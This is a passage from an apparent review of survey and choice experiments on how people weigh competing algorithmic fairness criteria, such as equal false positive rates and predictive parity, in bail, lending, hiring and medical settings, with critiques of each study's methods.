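| Gap between the two false positive rates | −0.2 | −0.8 |

The loan figures are about four times as large, probably because the loan survey used a range of 10 points and the bail survey a range of 40, so a single point looked bigger to people judging loans. The gap mattered least in both settings.

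In the bail survey, closing a 20-point gap adds 20 × 0.2 = 4 points to the probability that people choose a decision-maker. Cutting both groups' false positive rates by three points adds 3 × (0.6 + 0.8) = 4.2 points, so respondents valued the two changes about equally. Because the published coefficients are rounded, the equivalent cut could be anywhere from two to four points. In the loan survey, the largest possible gap was 10 points, and respondents valued closing it as much as cutting both rates by 1.3 points.

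Closing a gap means changing at least one of the two rates, and respondents' reactions depend heavily on which one changes. Suppose a bail algorithm wrongly jails 10% of low-risk white defendants and 30% of low-risk minority defendants. Lowering the minority rate to 10% would raise support for the algorithm by 20 points, but only four of those points would come from equality itself. Moving both rates to 20% would raise support by six points. Raising the white rate to 30% would also close the gap but would reduce support by eight points, so on average respondents did not want equality if it only meant more mistakes.

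We can also apply the bail coefficients to the lender, because the bail survey covered nearly the whole range of the lender's error rates. Suppose group A is a minority and the lender switches from the equal-precision design to the equal-error design.

- The 10-point fall in A's false positive rate adds 8 points of support.
- The 11-point rise in B's false positive rate takes away 6.6.
- Closing the 21-point gap adds 4.2.
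- The share of loans that end in default rises from 19% to 20%, which takes away 1.1.

The regression therefore predicts that about 55% of people would choose the equal-error design. If group A were white and group B the minority, it would predict an even split. Because the survey showed no figures for precision, neither prediction accounts for the main objection to the equal-error design, which is that refusals in group B rest on weaker evidence.

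### Why errors against minorities counted for more

Respondents gave more weight to false positives among minorities than among white people. Bansak and Paulson distinguish this from a concern about fairness, because they treat each group's false positive rate as a measure of injustice to individuals and only the gap between the groups' rates as a measure of unfairness. On their reading, respondents thought it worse to wrongly jail a minority defendant than a white one.

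The heavier weight on the minority rate can also be read as part of a concern about fairness. Suppose the gap between the two bail rates widens by one point while their average stays the same, so that one rate rises by half a point and the other falls by half a point. If the minority rate is higher, support falls by 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.3 points. If the white rate is higher, support falls by only 0.1. Respondents objected three times as strongly to a gap that disadvantaged minority defendants as to one that disadvantaged white defendants. By this measure, closing a 20-point gap against minority defendants raises support as much as cutting both rates by about four points, instead of three, which is still modest.

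A concern about past discrimination explains the extra weight on the minority rate better than a wish to reduce the number of victims. Wherever white applicants are the majority, one percentage point of false positives affects more white people than minority people, so someone who wanted to reduce the number of victims would give the white rate more weight. The extra weight on the minority rate was especially large among Democrats, smaller among white respondents and absent among Republicans. It was also large among nonwhite respondents, who may have been thinking of their own interests as well.

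This is a problem for anyone who wants to base an audit criterion on the results. Equalized odds treats a gap the same whichever group it harms, but a criterion built from these coefficients would tolerate a larger gap against white applicants than against minority applicants. Some people would see that as a correction for discrimination, and others would see it as discrimination.

### Whether respondents noticed the gap

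After the ten choices, Bansak and Paulson asked people directly which goal mattered most. In the bail group, 26% chose equal false positive rates and 20% chose low false positive rates. In the loan group, the figures were 24% and 18%. The ten choices had implied the opposite order, with low false positive rates mattering more than equal ones.

Bansak and Paulson suggest that people may support fairness more in principle than in practice, or that respondents may have given the answer they thought was expected. They also tested whether some respondents had not subtracted one rate from the other to find the gap. The gap had almost the same effect on people who finished quickly and people who took longer, and on people with and without a college degree.

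This test is reassuring but not conclusive, because respondents who were educated or answered slowly may not have calculated the gap either. The effect of the gap also stayed small among people who had named equal rates as their top priority. People who sincerely held that view would be unlikely to notice a large gap and ignore it, so some of them probably never noticed it. If so, the coefficient understates how much people care about the gap.

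Bansak and Paulson also compared attitudes to human and algorithmic decision-makers. When a pair contained one of each, people chose the human more often, by 7.6 points for bail and 4.3 points for loans, even though both were given performance figures from the same ranges. For bail, an algorithm needed a crime rate eight points lower to be equally popular, and no reduction in its false positive gap could have offset the preference for humans. The gap mattered about as much for humans as for algorithms, so the survey provides no evidence that the public wants a stricter fairness standard for machines.

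### Accuracy given up for equality

Mourali and colleagues asked about the trade-off more directly. Respondents chose between an "equal treatment" algorithm, which was more accurate but made more mistakes about one group, and a less accurate "equal impact" algorithm that removed the disparity. The first study, in August 2023, covered lending, insurance and health care. Its 1,975 US respondents picked the equal-impact algorithm 53.5% of the time.

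Support for the alternative to the equal-treatment algorithm fell from 65% to 56% to 39% as the alternative's loss of accuracy grew from 5 to 10 to 20 points. Support for it rose from 47% to 53% to 61% as the equal-treatment algorithm's disparity grew from 5% to 10% to 20%. Other features mattered less. Support was four points higher when the disadvantaged group was people of color than when it was women, and three points higher when a refusal had severe consequences. Whether loans were scarce or plentiful made no measurable difference.

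The estimates are average marginal component effects, so dividing one by another gives a rough trade-off rate. Raising the accuracy loss from 5 to 20 points reduced support by 25 points, and raising the disparity from 5% to 20% increased it by 14 points. People therefore gave up about 0.56 points of accuracy to remove one point of disparity. That figure is uncertain because respondents could interpret "20% more likely to be misclassified" in different ways.

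Mourali and colleagues recognized this problem and ran a second study with clearer numbers and 594 US respondents, all of whom had passed comprehension checks. The equal-treatment algorithm now classified 90 of every 100 loan applicants correctly. In the version with the largest disparity, it wrongly refused 5% of qualified men and 25% of qualified women. The equal-impact algorithm wrongly refused 15% of both and classified between 70 and 88 of every 100 applicants correctly, depending on the version. Since its rate of wrong refusals never changed, any further loss of accuracy had to come from loans to people who would not repay. Respondents were in effect deciding how many bad loans to accept in exchange for equal rates of wrong refusal.

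Each person made five choices, one for each level of accuracy loss, but saw only one level of disparity. Mourali and colleagues fitted a logit model with a random intercept, a constant for each respondent that represents their overall inclination towards the equal-impact algorithm. They left out the largest accuracy loss because a typing error meant some respondents saw a refusal rate of 917%.

| Accuracy loss of the equal-impact algorithm | 2 points | 5 points | 10 points | 15 points |
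|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that a middle respondent chooses it | 83% | 68% | 38% | 15% |
| Average probability across all respondents | 70% | 60% | 44% | 28% |

The first row contains the published figures. The model's coefficients reproduce them only when the personal constant is set to its middle value, so they describe one typical person rather than the share of the public who would support a system. The second row averages over the estimated spread of the constants. Its figures change more slowly because many people lean so strongly one way that accuracy hardly affects their choice. An auditor who wants to know the share of public support needs the second row.

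Disparity also had a large effect. The middle respondent had a 29% probability of choosing the equal-impact algorithm when the disparity was 4 points, 50% when it was 10 and 73% when it was 20. The average probabilities across respondents were about 38%, 50% and 63%.

On the logit scale, each point of accuracy lost reduced the appeal of the equal-impact algorithm by 0.25, and each point of disparity raised it by 0.12. The unrounded coefficients again give a trade-off rate, this time 0.46 points of accuracy per point of disparity, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.6. This is close to the 0.56 from the first study despite the different wording, and the agreement makes both figures more believable.

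At a rate of 0.46, closing the lender's 21-point gap in false positive rates is worth almost 10 points of accuracy. Switching to the equal-error design would lower accuracy by less than two points. Mourali and colleagues' model predicts that about 80% of people would choose the more equal system when the disparity is 20 points and the accuracy loss is 2. Bansak and Paulson's bail coefficients predicted 55% for much the same choice.

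Differences in the surveys probably explain much of this. Mourali and colleagues named one algorithm for its equal impact and told respondents that the other could disadvantage some groups because of historical biases in the data. Their respondents also had to show that they understood which algorithm treated women worse. Bansak and Paulson showed respondents a table of rates and left them to find the gap themselves. It is unclear which approach comes closer to what people would think after careful reflection. The first ensures that respondents notice the inequality, but it may also influence how they judge it.

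### Which way people lean and how they trade

In the second study of Mourali and colleagues, the personal constants had a variance of 5.97, or a standard deviation of 2.44. The coefficient for each point of accuracy was 0.25, so one standard deviation was equivalent to about 10 points of accuracy. At an average level of disparity, the median respondent was indifferent between the algorithms when the equal-impact one was about 8 points less accurate. Someone one standard deviation more favorable to it would have accepted a loss of almost 18 points. About a fifth of people would have rejected it even if it had been just as accurate.

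This is strong evidence of disagreement, but it does not show that people have different trade-off rates. The model for person i is

V = aᵢ − 0.25 × (accuracy loss) + 0.12 × (disparity)

and only the constant aᵢ varies between people. Everyone has the same two coefficients, and therefore the same trade-off rate, because the model assumes it.

Two people could choose the equal-impact algorithm all five times for different reasons. One might care intensely about disparity and switch if it were small, while the other might dislike "equal treatment" as described and never switch. The model gives both a high constant. A mixed logit with varying coefficients could distinguish them if each had seen several levels of disparity, but each person in this study saw only one, so no model can recover how a particular respondent would have reacted to other levels.

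The first study did vary both accuracy and disparity for each person, and its data are public. Mourali and colleagues used them to estimate average effects and compare groups, again with random intercepts. One comparison suggests that trade-off rates vary, since a growing disparity changed Republicans' choices less than Democrats', while accuracy affected both about equally.

The parties differed much more in their general leaning. In the first study, the probability of choosing the equal-impact algorithm was 66% for Democrats, 54% for independents and 33% for Republicans. In the second, the figures were 66%, 41% and 34%. Women chose it more often than men in both studies, and in the first study, Black respondents chose it more often than white respondents. People who agreed that society should distribute goods equally or according to need also favored the equal-impact algorithm, while people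 who emphasized effort or inherited status favored equal treatment.

Bansak and Paulson, by contrast, found only limited differences between the parties in how they weighed performance figures. The two findings are compatible if party identity mainly affects how people respond to named principles. Unlike a false positive rate of 23%, "equal treatment" and "equal impact" correspond to familiar positions in American politics. The wording of a survey meant to guide an audit might therefore affect whether it measures partisan loyalty or something more specific.

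Bansak and Paulson found that average effects were similar across race, party, education and several other characteristics, and concluded from this that the public has largely consistent preferences about performance. Similar averages don't show how much people disagree within each group.

### An attempt to estimate each person's weights

In *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models*, a study of job matching, Yokota and Nakao (2025) looked for such differences by fitting a separate model to each respondent. They recruited 837 US workers through Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk. Each task showed ten job applicants' race, level of expertise and whether an employer had hired them, along with the predictions of two AI models. Respondents chose the better model 20 times. The models' predictions differed for only two applicants in each task.

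Yokota and Nakao used each person's choices to estimate weights on seven measures. Four concerned performance: accuracy, precision, sensitivity (100% minus the false negative rate) and specificity (100% minus the false positive rate). A "positive" here is a predicted hire, which is the outcome that favors the applicant.

The other three concerned fairness. The first, a measure of statistical parity, was the rate at which the model predicted success for Black applicants divided by the rate for white applicants. The second was the same ratio among applicants who had been hired. The third, which Yokota and Nakao call counterfactual fairness, was the share of all applicants who had high expertise and a favorable prediction.

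Yokota and Nakao then sorted people into five clusters by their estimated weights, using k-means, which groups nearby points. The two largest clusters, with 377 and 368 people, gave the fairness measures little weight either way. The other three, with 41, 29 and 22 people, had definite and conflicting views about them. Yokota and Nakao conclude that 89% of respondents cared only about performance.

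This is doubtful because the model assumes that a higher ratio is always better or always worse, but a ratio is fairest when it equals 1. A person who wants equality would prefer 1 to both 0.5 and 2. If the tasks include ratios both above and below 1, a straight line fitted to that person's choices can easily have a slope near zero, making them look indifferent even if they care strongly about equality.

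The difference between the two large clusters is also suspicious. People in one appeared to value specificity and dislike precision, and people in the other appeared to do the reverse, but the two measures usually move together. Suppose an employer hired five of ten applicants. If a model predicts all five hires correctly but adds one false positive, specificity falls from 100% to 80% and precision from 100% to 83%. Hardly anyone would want one to rise and the other to fall. When two measures are this closely related, estimates from a small number of answers often give one a large positive weight and the other a large negative one, more or less at random. This would produce two clusters of almost equal size with opposite signs. Yokota and Nakao also swap the descriptions of the two clusters at one point in their discussion.

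A mixed logit or latent class model would have been safer than estimating each person's seven weights separately from only that person's 20 answers. K-means treats these estimates as exact, so the groups it finds can reflect random error. Many respondents may also have been careless or untruthful, since almost 95% reported having developed a machine learning model, which is unlikely for ordinary crowdworkers.

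### Fairness as one feature among many

Most other experiments treat fairness as a single attribute, if they include it at all. Zhang and colleagues collected 163 attributes from 27 studies of AI in health care, and only 7 were about fairness. Each of the 7 came from a different study, so in no study could people weigh one fairness attribute against another. Fairness was never the most or least important attribute. How well the technology worked was the most important attribute in 17 of the 30 applications.

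Such rankings depend partly on the levels researchers choose. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a study in which diagnostic accuracy ranged from 60% to 100% while waiting time ranged only from 0 to 30 minutes. An attribute with a wider range can influence choices more. Fairness may therefore rank low because the survey offered only small differences in it.

Carroll and colleagues included "justice and fairness" among 11 ethical principles. Each of their 829 respondents in four countries imagined using an AI system for medical treatment, a bank loan or education, and chose between paired systems that each displayed four principles. The description of fairness combined three promises: the developers had designed the system to be fair, it prevented bias or discrimination, and users could appeal its decisions. Someone who chose a system displaying fairness may therefore have mainly wanted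 the right to appeal.

In the plain logit, fairness had a coefficient of 0.18 relative to solidarity, the least valued principle. Fairness ranked second, between privacy (0.23) and transparency (0.16). The differences are small. The model predicts that 51% of people would choose a system offering privacy over an otherwise identical one offering fairness. Among people imagining a loan application, fairness ranked first.

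The latent class model shows strong minority views that are not visible in the average. Fairness had the largest coefficient in only one of the four classes, which contained 32% of respondents. In a class with 13% of respondents, privacy had a coefficient of 1.57 and fairness 0.21. In another, with 8%, avoiding harm had a coefficient of 2.08 and fairness 0.54. The mixed logit adds nothing reliable. The paper lists it with only 11 parameters, too few to include a spread for each weight, which is a further sign that something went wrong in the fitting.

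Chinese respondents had lower coefficients than the overall average on almost every principle, including fairness, but this may reflect noisier answers rather than less concern. Their ranking of the principles is more informative, and they put fairness first, ahead of transparency.

Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, represented fairness by the data used to train a system. They asked 3,000 US adults to imagine that an AI system was diagnosing a rash and to make six choices, each between two medical visits. Training on data representative of the US population made people 11.9 percentage points more likely to choose a visit, compared with giving no information about the data. The presence of a clinician added 18.4 points, and a system that outperformed specialists added 32.5 points compared with one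 that did worse than a general practitioner.

Disclosing that the data were disproportionately white, male and wealthy had no significant effect compared with saying nothing. Respondents may not have minded, or they may have assumed the data were unrepresentative when told nothing. The second explanation would fit their clear preference for representative data. Respondents also valued outside checks on the system. Approval by the US Food and Drug Administration and certification by the Mayo Clinic, a well-known hospital group, each added 11.1 points, while certification by a local hospital added 7.8. The experiment did not specify what standard the system had to meet for approval, so the results show support for auditing in general but not for a particular criterion.

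An audit of equal error rates also needs people to share sensitive information such as their ethnicity. He, Jahangirirad and colleagues (2026), in *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data*, studied willingness to do so among 833 job seekers in Europe. When respondents ranked the features of a data-sharing scheme directly, they put privacy risks first. When they judged complete schemes, the fairness goal and the payment mattered more. Bansak and Paulson's survey found the opposite pattern, with fairness mattering more in direct questions than in choices. It seems that neither method consistently makes people look more concerned about fairness, and that the result depends on what else they are considering.

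### The comparison still missing

None of these studies fits a mixed logit to choices between conflicting group fairness criteria. The table shows what each study would need before an auditor could use it to choose between equalized odds and predictive parity.

| Study | What stood for fairness | Analysis | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bansak and Paulson | False positive rates of two groups | Linear regression | False negative rates and precision by group; differences between individuals |
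| Mourali and colleagues | Disparity in misclassification or in wrong refusals | Average effects; logit with random intercepts | Precision by group; varying trade-off rates |
| Yokota and Nakao | Ratios between groups, plus a measure of expertise | A separate logit for each person, then clustering | Precision by group; a measure that is best at equality; reliable individual weights |
| Carroll and colleagues | One label covering several promises | Plain, mixed and latent class logits | Any measured difference between groups |
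| Bracic and colleagues | Representative training data | Average effects | Any measured difference between groups |

Several health studies in Zhang and colleagues' review fitted mixed logits that included a fairness attribute. Each study had only one such attribute, so it could measure how people weigh fairness against accuracy or privacy, but not how they weigh one kind of fairness against another. The children's social care survey would not allow that comparison either, because none of its attributes compares groups.

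Researchers could answer part of the question with the data Bansak and Paulson have published, which contain ten choices from each of about 9,000 people, with all the rates varying from task to task. A mixed logit fitted to these data could estimate how widely people differ in the number of extra defaults they would accept for a smaller false positive gap. It could also test whether the people who care most about that gap also care most about errors against minorities.

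Solving the lender's problem would require new data from an experiment that varies both the gap in false positive rates and the gap in precision, and shows both to respondents. Existing experiments give a rough value for closing the gap in false positive rates, but that value changes considerably with the wording of the survey. They give no value for closing the gap in precision.

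## What people choose when shown the fairness definitions themselves

Researchers can test more directly whether people prefer equal error rates or equal precision by showing them the competing definitions, or decisions that follow from them, and seeing which they favor. They have done this since 2018 for courts, loans, medicine and job services, and the most favored definition has differed from study to study. Predictive parity, which the invented lender's equal-precision design satisfies, has never been the favorite, but few studies have included it as an option.

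### Working out a definition from someone's judgments

In the main experiment of *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness* (Srivastava, Heidari and Krause, 2019), respondents saw ten people of different races and genders, what two algorithms had predicted about each of them, and what actually happened. They then said which algorithm was more discriminatory. The two algorithms always had the same overall accuracy. The researchers did not explain any fairness definitions to respondents, but inferred from each person's answers which of four criteria they seemed to follow: statistical parity, equal accuracy, equal false negative rates or predictive parity.

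An invented test shows how this works. Five defendants are Black and five are white, and two in each group go on to reoffend.

| | Algorithm 1 | Algorithm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | Wrongly flags one Black defendant, misses one white reoffender | Wrongly flags one Black defendant, misses one Black reoffender |
| Black defendants flagged | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| White defendants flagged | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
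| Correct predictions, Black defendants | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Correct predictions, white defendants | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Someone who follows statistical parity will call Algorithm 1 more discriminatory, and someone who follows equal accuracy will choose Algorithm 2. Because people answer with some noise, the model assumes only that they are more likely to choose the algorithm with more inequality on the measure they care about. For two groups with rates b₁ and b₂ and an average rate of μ, the measure of inequality is

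[(b₁/μ)² + (b₂/μ)² − 2] / 4

For the shares flagged, this is 0.125 under Algorithm 1 and zero under Algorithm 2. For the shares misclassified, it is zero and 0.5.

The software starts by giving each criterion a probability of 25%. After every answer, it updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule and picks the test that should best separate the remaining criteria. In simulations, identifying a person's criterion took at least 600 answers with randomly chosen tests and about 20 with adaptive ones, so no respondent had to answer more than 20.

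In a study by Srivastava and colleagues, 80 of 100 crowdworkers judging crime predictions matched statistical parity with a probability above 80%. The researchers had predicted that most people would follow equal error rates in this scenario. In a second scenario, about predicting skin cancer, 73 of 100 matched statistical parity. Two people matched predictive parity in the crime scenario and nobody did in the cancer scenario.

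They then repeated the experiment, dropping statistical parity from the candidate criteria and adding equal false positive rates and equal false omission rates (the share of unflagged people who turn out to have the outcome). Each scenario had 50 respondents, about half of whom matched no criterion. In the crime scenario, 32% matched equal false positive rates and 18% matched equal false negative rates. In the cancer scenario, 28% matched equal accuracy and 18% matched equal false positive rates.

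Only one of these 100 people made choices that matched predictive parity, even though this version showed respondents the calculated measures. This is the closest any study comes to the lender's choice, and the result favors the equal-error design. But respondents were judging discrimination, and a loan officer might object to unequal precision because it makes the flags unreliable, without considering it discriminatory.

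### Choosing between concrete alternatives

Other researchers turn each definition into a decision and ask people to judge the decisions. In *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?*, Saxena, Huang and colleagues (2019) described two people who had each applied for a $50,000 loan from a lender with only $50,000 to lend. Crowdworkers rated the fairness of giving all the money to the applicant more likely to repay, splitting it equally, or dividing it in proportion to the applicants' repayment rates. With rates of 70% and 40%, the proportional split is $31,818 and $18,182.

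The 200 people in the first experiment rated the proportional split fairer than the equal one at every pair of repayment rates. They also rated it fairer than giving everything to the applicant with the higher rate, except when the two rates were very far apart. A second experiment with 1,800 people added the applicants' race, and people again rated the proportional split fairest overall. When the repayment rates were far apart, they rated giving everything to the applicant with the higher rate as fairer than an equal split only if that applicant was Black. Bansak and Paulson's respondents also applied different standards depending on which group gained.

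Saxena and colleagues call the proportional rule "calibrated fairness", but it is unrelated to calibrated risk scores and doesn't compare groups. It also applies only to things that can be divided, whereas the invented lender either grants a loan or refuses it. The finding therefore shows that people want repayment prospects to count, but not which of the lender's designs they would prefer.

In *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning*, Harrison, Hanson and colleagues (2020) asked 502 crowdworkers about fairness between groups. Each person compared two models for deciding bail. One model treated Black and white defendants equally on one measure and unequally on another, and the second model did the reverse. The measures were accuracy, the false positive rate (defendants wrongly denied bail), the share granted bail, and whether the model used race.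 These four measures made six pairs, and each pair had one version that disadvantaged Black defendants and one that disadvantaged white defendants, for a total of 12 versions with about 42 people each.

Respondents preferred equal false positive rates to equal accuracy by 54% to 15% when white defendants were at a disadvantage and by 57% to 18% when Black defendants were. The rest were unsure. Respondents also preferred equal false positive rates to equal shares granted bail, by 47% to 16%, but only when white defendants were at a disadvantage. In the nine versions without a statistically significant preference, at least 24% of respondents favored each option.

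The comparison with accuracy is flawed because some people may have chosen the model with equal false positive rates for making fewer mistakes. That model was correct for 79% of one group and 53% of the other, an average of 66% if the groups are the same size. The model with equal accuracy was correct for only 61% of each group, and its average false positive rate was almost identical.

Harrison and colleagues suggest that their result may help explain the anger over COMPAS, which they describe as having equal accuracy, but Northpointe defended it on the grounds of equal precision. The difference also matters for the lender, whose equal-error design has the smaller gap in both accuracy and false positive rates. People who want equal accuracy would therefore choose the same design as people who want equal false positive rates.

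### Picking a criterion from a list

Several recent studies describe the criteria in words and let people choose. One common option is equality of opportunity, which requires that the same share of the people who merit the favorable decision receive it in each group. In lending, those people are the good payers, so equality of opportunity means equal false positive rates.

Kandul, Hertweck and Leicht-Deobald (2026) put 109 science and engineering students in charge of an employment agency that uses predictions to decide which job seekers to coach. The students saw one two-by-two table for Black job seekers and another for white job seekers. About half then picked one of four fairness criteria directly. The others answered two guiding questions, and their answers determined the criterion.

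The first question was who benefits: everyone who gets coaching, only those who get coaching and then find a job, or everyone whose prediction is correct. The second was who deserves to be counted: all job seekers, or only those who would find a job after coaching.

| Criterion | Chosen without guidance (54 students) | Chosen with guidance (55 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal accuracy | 19 | 6 |
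| Equality of opportunity | 17 | 31 |
| Statistical parity | 14 | 8 |
| Equal share of all job seekers coached into a job | 4 | 10 |

Kandul and colleagues emphasize the rise in the last row, reporting a z-score of 3.28. Calculated from the counts, the score is only about 1.7, below the usual threshold of 1.96. The move towards equality of opportunity is clearer, with a z-score of about 2.6.

Yet the guidance may have produced that move without changing anyone's mind. Its two questions allow six combinations of answers, and three of them lead to equality of opportunity, because counting only people who would find a job always leads to that definition. Students clicking at random would choose it 50% of the time, and 56% of students actually chose it. The guided answers as a whole are statistically indistinguishable from random clicking.

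Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026), in *I think this is fair*, gave people far more freedom. They held individual sessions of nearly two hours with people who had no AI expertise and analyzed the choices of 26 of them. Participants explored a credit-rating model that used 20 features of each applicant. They decided which features the model should not discriminate on, chose a fairness criterion for each, and set the largest deviation they would accept, thinking aloud throughout.

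The 26 participants produced 128 pairs of a feature and a criterion. They chose counterfactual fairness most often, in 31 pairs. It requires that an applicant's result stay the same if only that feature changes. Participants designed their own criterion 28 times, usually by combining existing ones, and chose equality of opportunity 20 times. They chose equalized odds 10 times and never chose statistical parity. They could also choose a version of predictive parity based on approved applicants, but the published counts imply that at most three people chose it on its own.

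These totals don't show that 20 of the 26 participants used different criteria for different features. For whether an applicant was a foreign worker, the most common choice was equalized odds, and some participants wanted to protect both qualified and unqualified people. *EARN Fairness* (2024) likewise found little agreement. Equality of opportunity and equalized odds were each the first choice of one of its 18 participants. The participants later negotiated over the criteria in groups.

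### Starting points and cutoffs

People's views can also depend on what they know about the groups before any system is built. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) told respondents how accurate a cancer-prediction model was when trained on each of two races separately, for example 88% for Race A and 78% for Race B. Respondents then rated the fairness of three models trained on both races: one 88% accurate for both, one 83% accurate for both, and one that kept the original 88% and 78%.

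When respondents saw no difference between the separate models, or no information about them, they preferred equal accuracy. When they saw a ten-point difference, they gave the highest average rating to the model that kept it. This is surprising, because another model raised accuracy for Race B by ten points without lowering it for Race A. Respondents may have regarded the difference as natural, or doubted that anyone could build the better model. The evidence that they rated the better model lower is also weaker than the evidence that they rated the 83% compromise lower.

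The amount of training data affected these judgments. The preference for keeping the gap was clearest when the race with more data had the lower accuracy, so a lack of data could not explain the gap. When the race with more data had the higher accuracy, the three models' ratings did not differ significantly. Standard fairness criteria don't take the cause of a gap into account. The analysis included only 85 of the 380 people who began the survey, and those 85 were mostly young and technically trained, so the result is weak evidence about the wider public.

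*Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, by Hsiao, Roth and colleagues, describes a University of Pennsylvania tool that would let users move risk thresholds and watch competing fairness measures change.

Every setting on such a tool corresponds to a possible system, so users cannot choose an impossible option. But each move changes several measures, so a user's final setting does not reveal which ones they were trying to equalize. Hsiao and colleagues plan to study which settings people consider fair and whether the tool's design influences their answers. Their abstract contains no results.

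### Why the winners differ

| Study | Domain | Task | Criterion that did best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues, main experiment | Crime; cancer | Say which of two algorithms is more discriminatory | Statistical parity (80%; 73%) |
| Srivastava and colleagues, without statistical parity | Crime; cancer | Same question, with the measures displayed | Equal false positive rates (32%); equal accuracy (28%) |
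| Saxena and colleagues | Loans | Rate three ways to divide $50,000 | Division in proportion to repayment rates |
| Harrison and colleagues | Bail | Choose between two models with opposite flaws | Equal false positive rates over equal accuracy (54% and 57%) |
| Kandul and colleagues, no guidance | Job coaching | Pick one of four criteria | Equal accuracy (35%) |
| Kandul and colleagues, guidance | Job coaching | Answer two questions that lead to a criterion | Equality of opportunity (56%) |
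| Luo and colleagues | Credit rating | Pick or design a criterion for each feature | Counterfactual fairness (24% of pairs) |
| Tong and colleagues | Cancer | Rate three models | Equal accuracy, or keeping the gap if respondents had seen one |

These differences may arise because people want different criteria in different domains. The second experiment by Srivastava and colleagues supports this, since it used the same method for crime and cancer predictions. Equal accuracy matched the answers of 28% of people judging cancer predictions and nobody judging crime predictions. Equal false negative rates matched the answers of 18% for crime and nobody for cancer.

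The domain can also affect which groups disagree. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,193 people about hiring and bail. Respondents generally approved of algorithms that treated similar individuals alike regardless of group. Opinions on algorithms that favored historically marginalized groups split along political lines for hiring and along racial lines for bail.

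But the domain doesn't fully explain people's choices. Both criminal justice experiments concerned Black and white defendants, yet participants preferred statistical parity by a wide margin in one and never significantly preferred it to equal false positive rates in the other. Participants in the credit-rating sessions also changed criteria from feature to feature within a single domain.

The effect of how researchers put the question is better documented. Kandul and colleagues assigned the guidance at random, and Tong and colleagues reversed people's average preference by adding two accuracy figures. In a small test with 20 people per scenario, Srivastava and colleagues displayed each measure instead of leaving people to judge from the raw predictions. Statistical parity still matched the choices of 17 of 20 people for crime, but for cancer it matched only 9 of 20 (45%), down from 73%. Srivastava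 and colleagues incorrectly describe this as a majority in both scenarios, since 9 of 20 is less than half.

The wording of the question may also matter. In Harrison and colleagues' study, 39% of respondents rated at least one model as having little or no bias but also as not very fair. Some of them objected to a high error rate even when it was equal for both groups, an objection that a question about discrimination would not capture.

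The third explanation is that people's choices depend on which criteria they are offered, and this removes part of the apparent conflict over criminal justice. Srivastava and colleagues never included statistical parity and equal false positive rates in the same experiment. Their first experiment could not identify people who cared only about false positives. In the invented test with ten defendants, such a person would have no reason to prefer either algorithm, because both wrongly flag one of the three Black defendants who do not reoffend and none of the white defendants who do not reoffend. The high score for statistical parity therefore doesn't show that people prefer it to equal false positive rates.

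Studies also differ in whether they offer criteria about individuals. Counterfactual fairness did best in the credit-rating sessions, but the bail experiment did not offer it. The closest option there was a model that ignored race, which is a weaker condition because other information about a defendant can reveal race.

The studies agree more than the names of their criteria suggest. Equal false positive rates in bail and equality of opportunity in job coaching both protect people who merit the favorable decision. Participants in the bail experiment preferred this kind of criterion to equal accuracy. It also came first among the guided students and was the most popular standard group criterion in the credit-rating sessions. Similarly, Kandul and colleagues report that Sengewald and colleagues found that people considered hiring systems fairer under equality of opportunity or equalized odds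 than under statistical parity. Lima and colleagues report that laypeople in a study by Cheng and colleagues preferred equalized odds for predicting child maltreatment.

For lending, this suggests testing whether good payers in every group face the same risk of refusal. There is less support for also requiring equal false negative rates, as equalized odds does. But the evidence comes mostly from small samples, and the guided students' choices were consistent with choosing at random.

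### What a choice experiment can separate, and what it can hide

None of these methods separates the effect of a person's preferred criterion from the effect of the gap's size. The students in the job-coaching experiment calculated the gap on their chosen criterion and then rated the agency's decisions. Those who had chosen equal accuracy found a five-point gap and gave an average rating of 4.2 out of 7. Those who had chosen the share of job seekers coached into work found a 23-point gap and gave 2.5. Kandul and colleagues conclude from a regression that the size of the gap matters and the criterion doesn't. But each criterion came with only one gap, so it is hard to separate the two effects with these data. A choice experiment would show participants gaps of several sizes on every criterion.

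A choice experiment could also vary average accuracy independently of the gaps, which would remove the flaw in the bail comparison. Because each person would choose several times, at different gap sizes, the experiment could help distinguish opposing camps from general indecision and show what would make people switch sides.

However, a choice experiment measures preferences only for the attributes the researcher includes. A survey with the lender's six error figures would not reveal that people want to design their own criterion, or that they object to a model using an applicant's telephone registration, as 15 of the 26 participants in the credit-rating sessions did. Its analysis would also assign weights to everyone, including people like the half of respondents who matched no criterion when Srivastava and colleagues left out statistical parity. In the main experiment, one respondent who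 matched no criterion explained some answers by false negative rates and others by accuracy within groups. A mixed logit would treat such changes as noise around a fixed set of weights, although the person may be applying different principles to different cases.

Participants in the credit-rating sessions also set tolerances, which auditors need and the usual logit formula cannot provide. For the most common pairings of a feature and a standard criterion, they accepted average deviations of between 3.2% and 6%. Luo and colleagues compare this with the 10% or 20% that experts often allow. But participants set these limits without seeing the consequences that strict limits might have. For example, bringing every gap below five points by refusing fewer people would more than double the invented lender's bad loans. A choice experiment could show such consequences next to each tolerance and measure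 how many people would still choose the strict one.

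## Whether the answers measure real preferences, and whose

A researcher can design the tasks well, fit the mixed logit correctly and still report the wrong trade-off rate. Respondents may misread the table, answer inconsistently, or choose differently than they would if their choice had consequences. They may also differ from the public that the auditor wants to consult, and some responses may come from bots.

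### Whether respondents understand the criteria

In *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020) asked 349 US adults from an online panel to imagine a hiring manager who has to follow a fairness rule. Each person read an illustrated description of one of four rules (statistical parity, equalized odds, equal false positive rates or equal false negative rates) and then answered nine questions, such as whether the rule always let the manager make offers only to the most qualified applicants.

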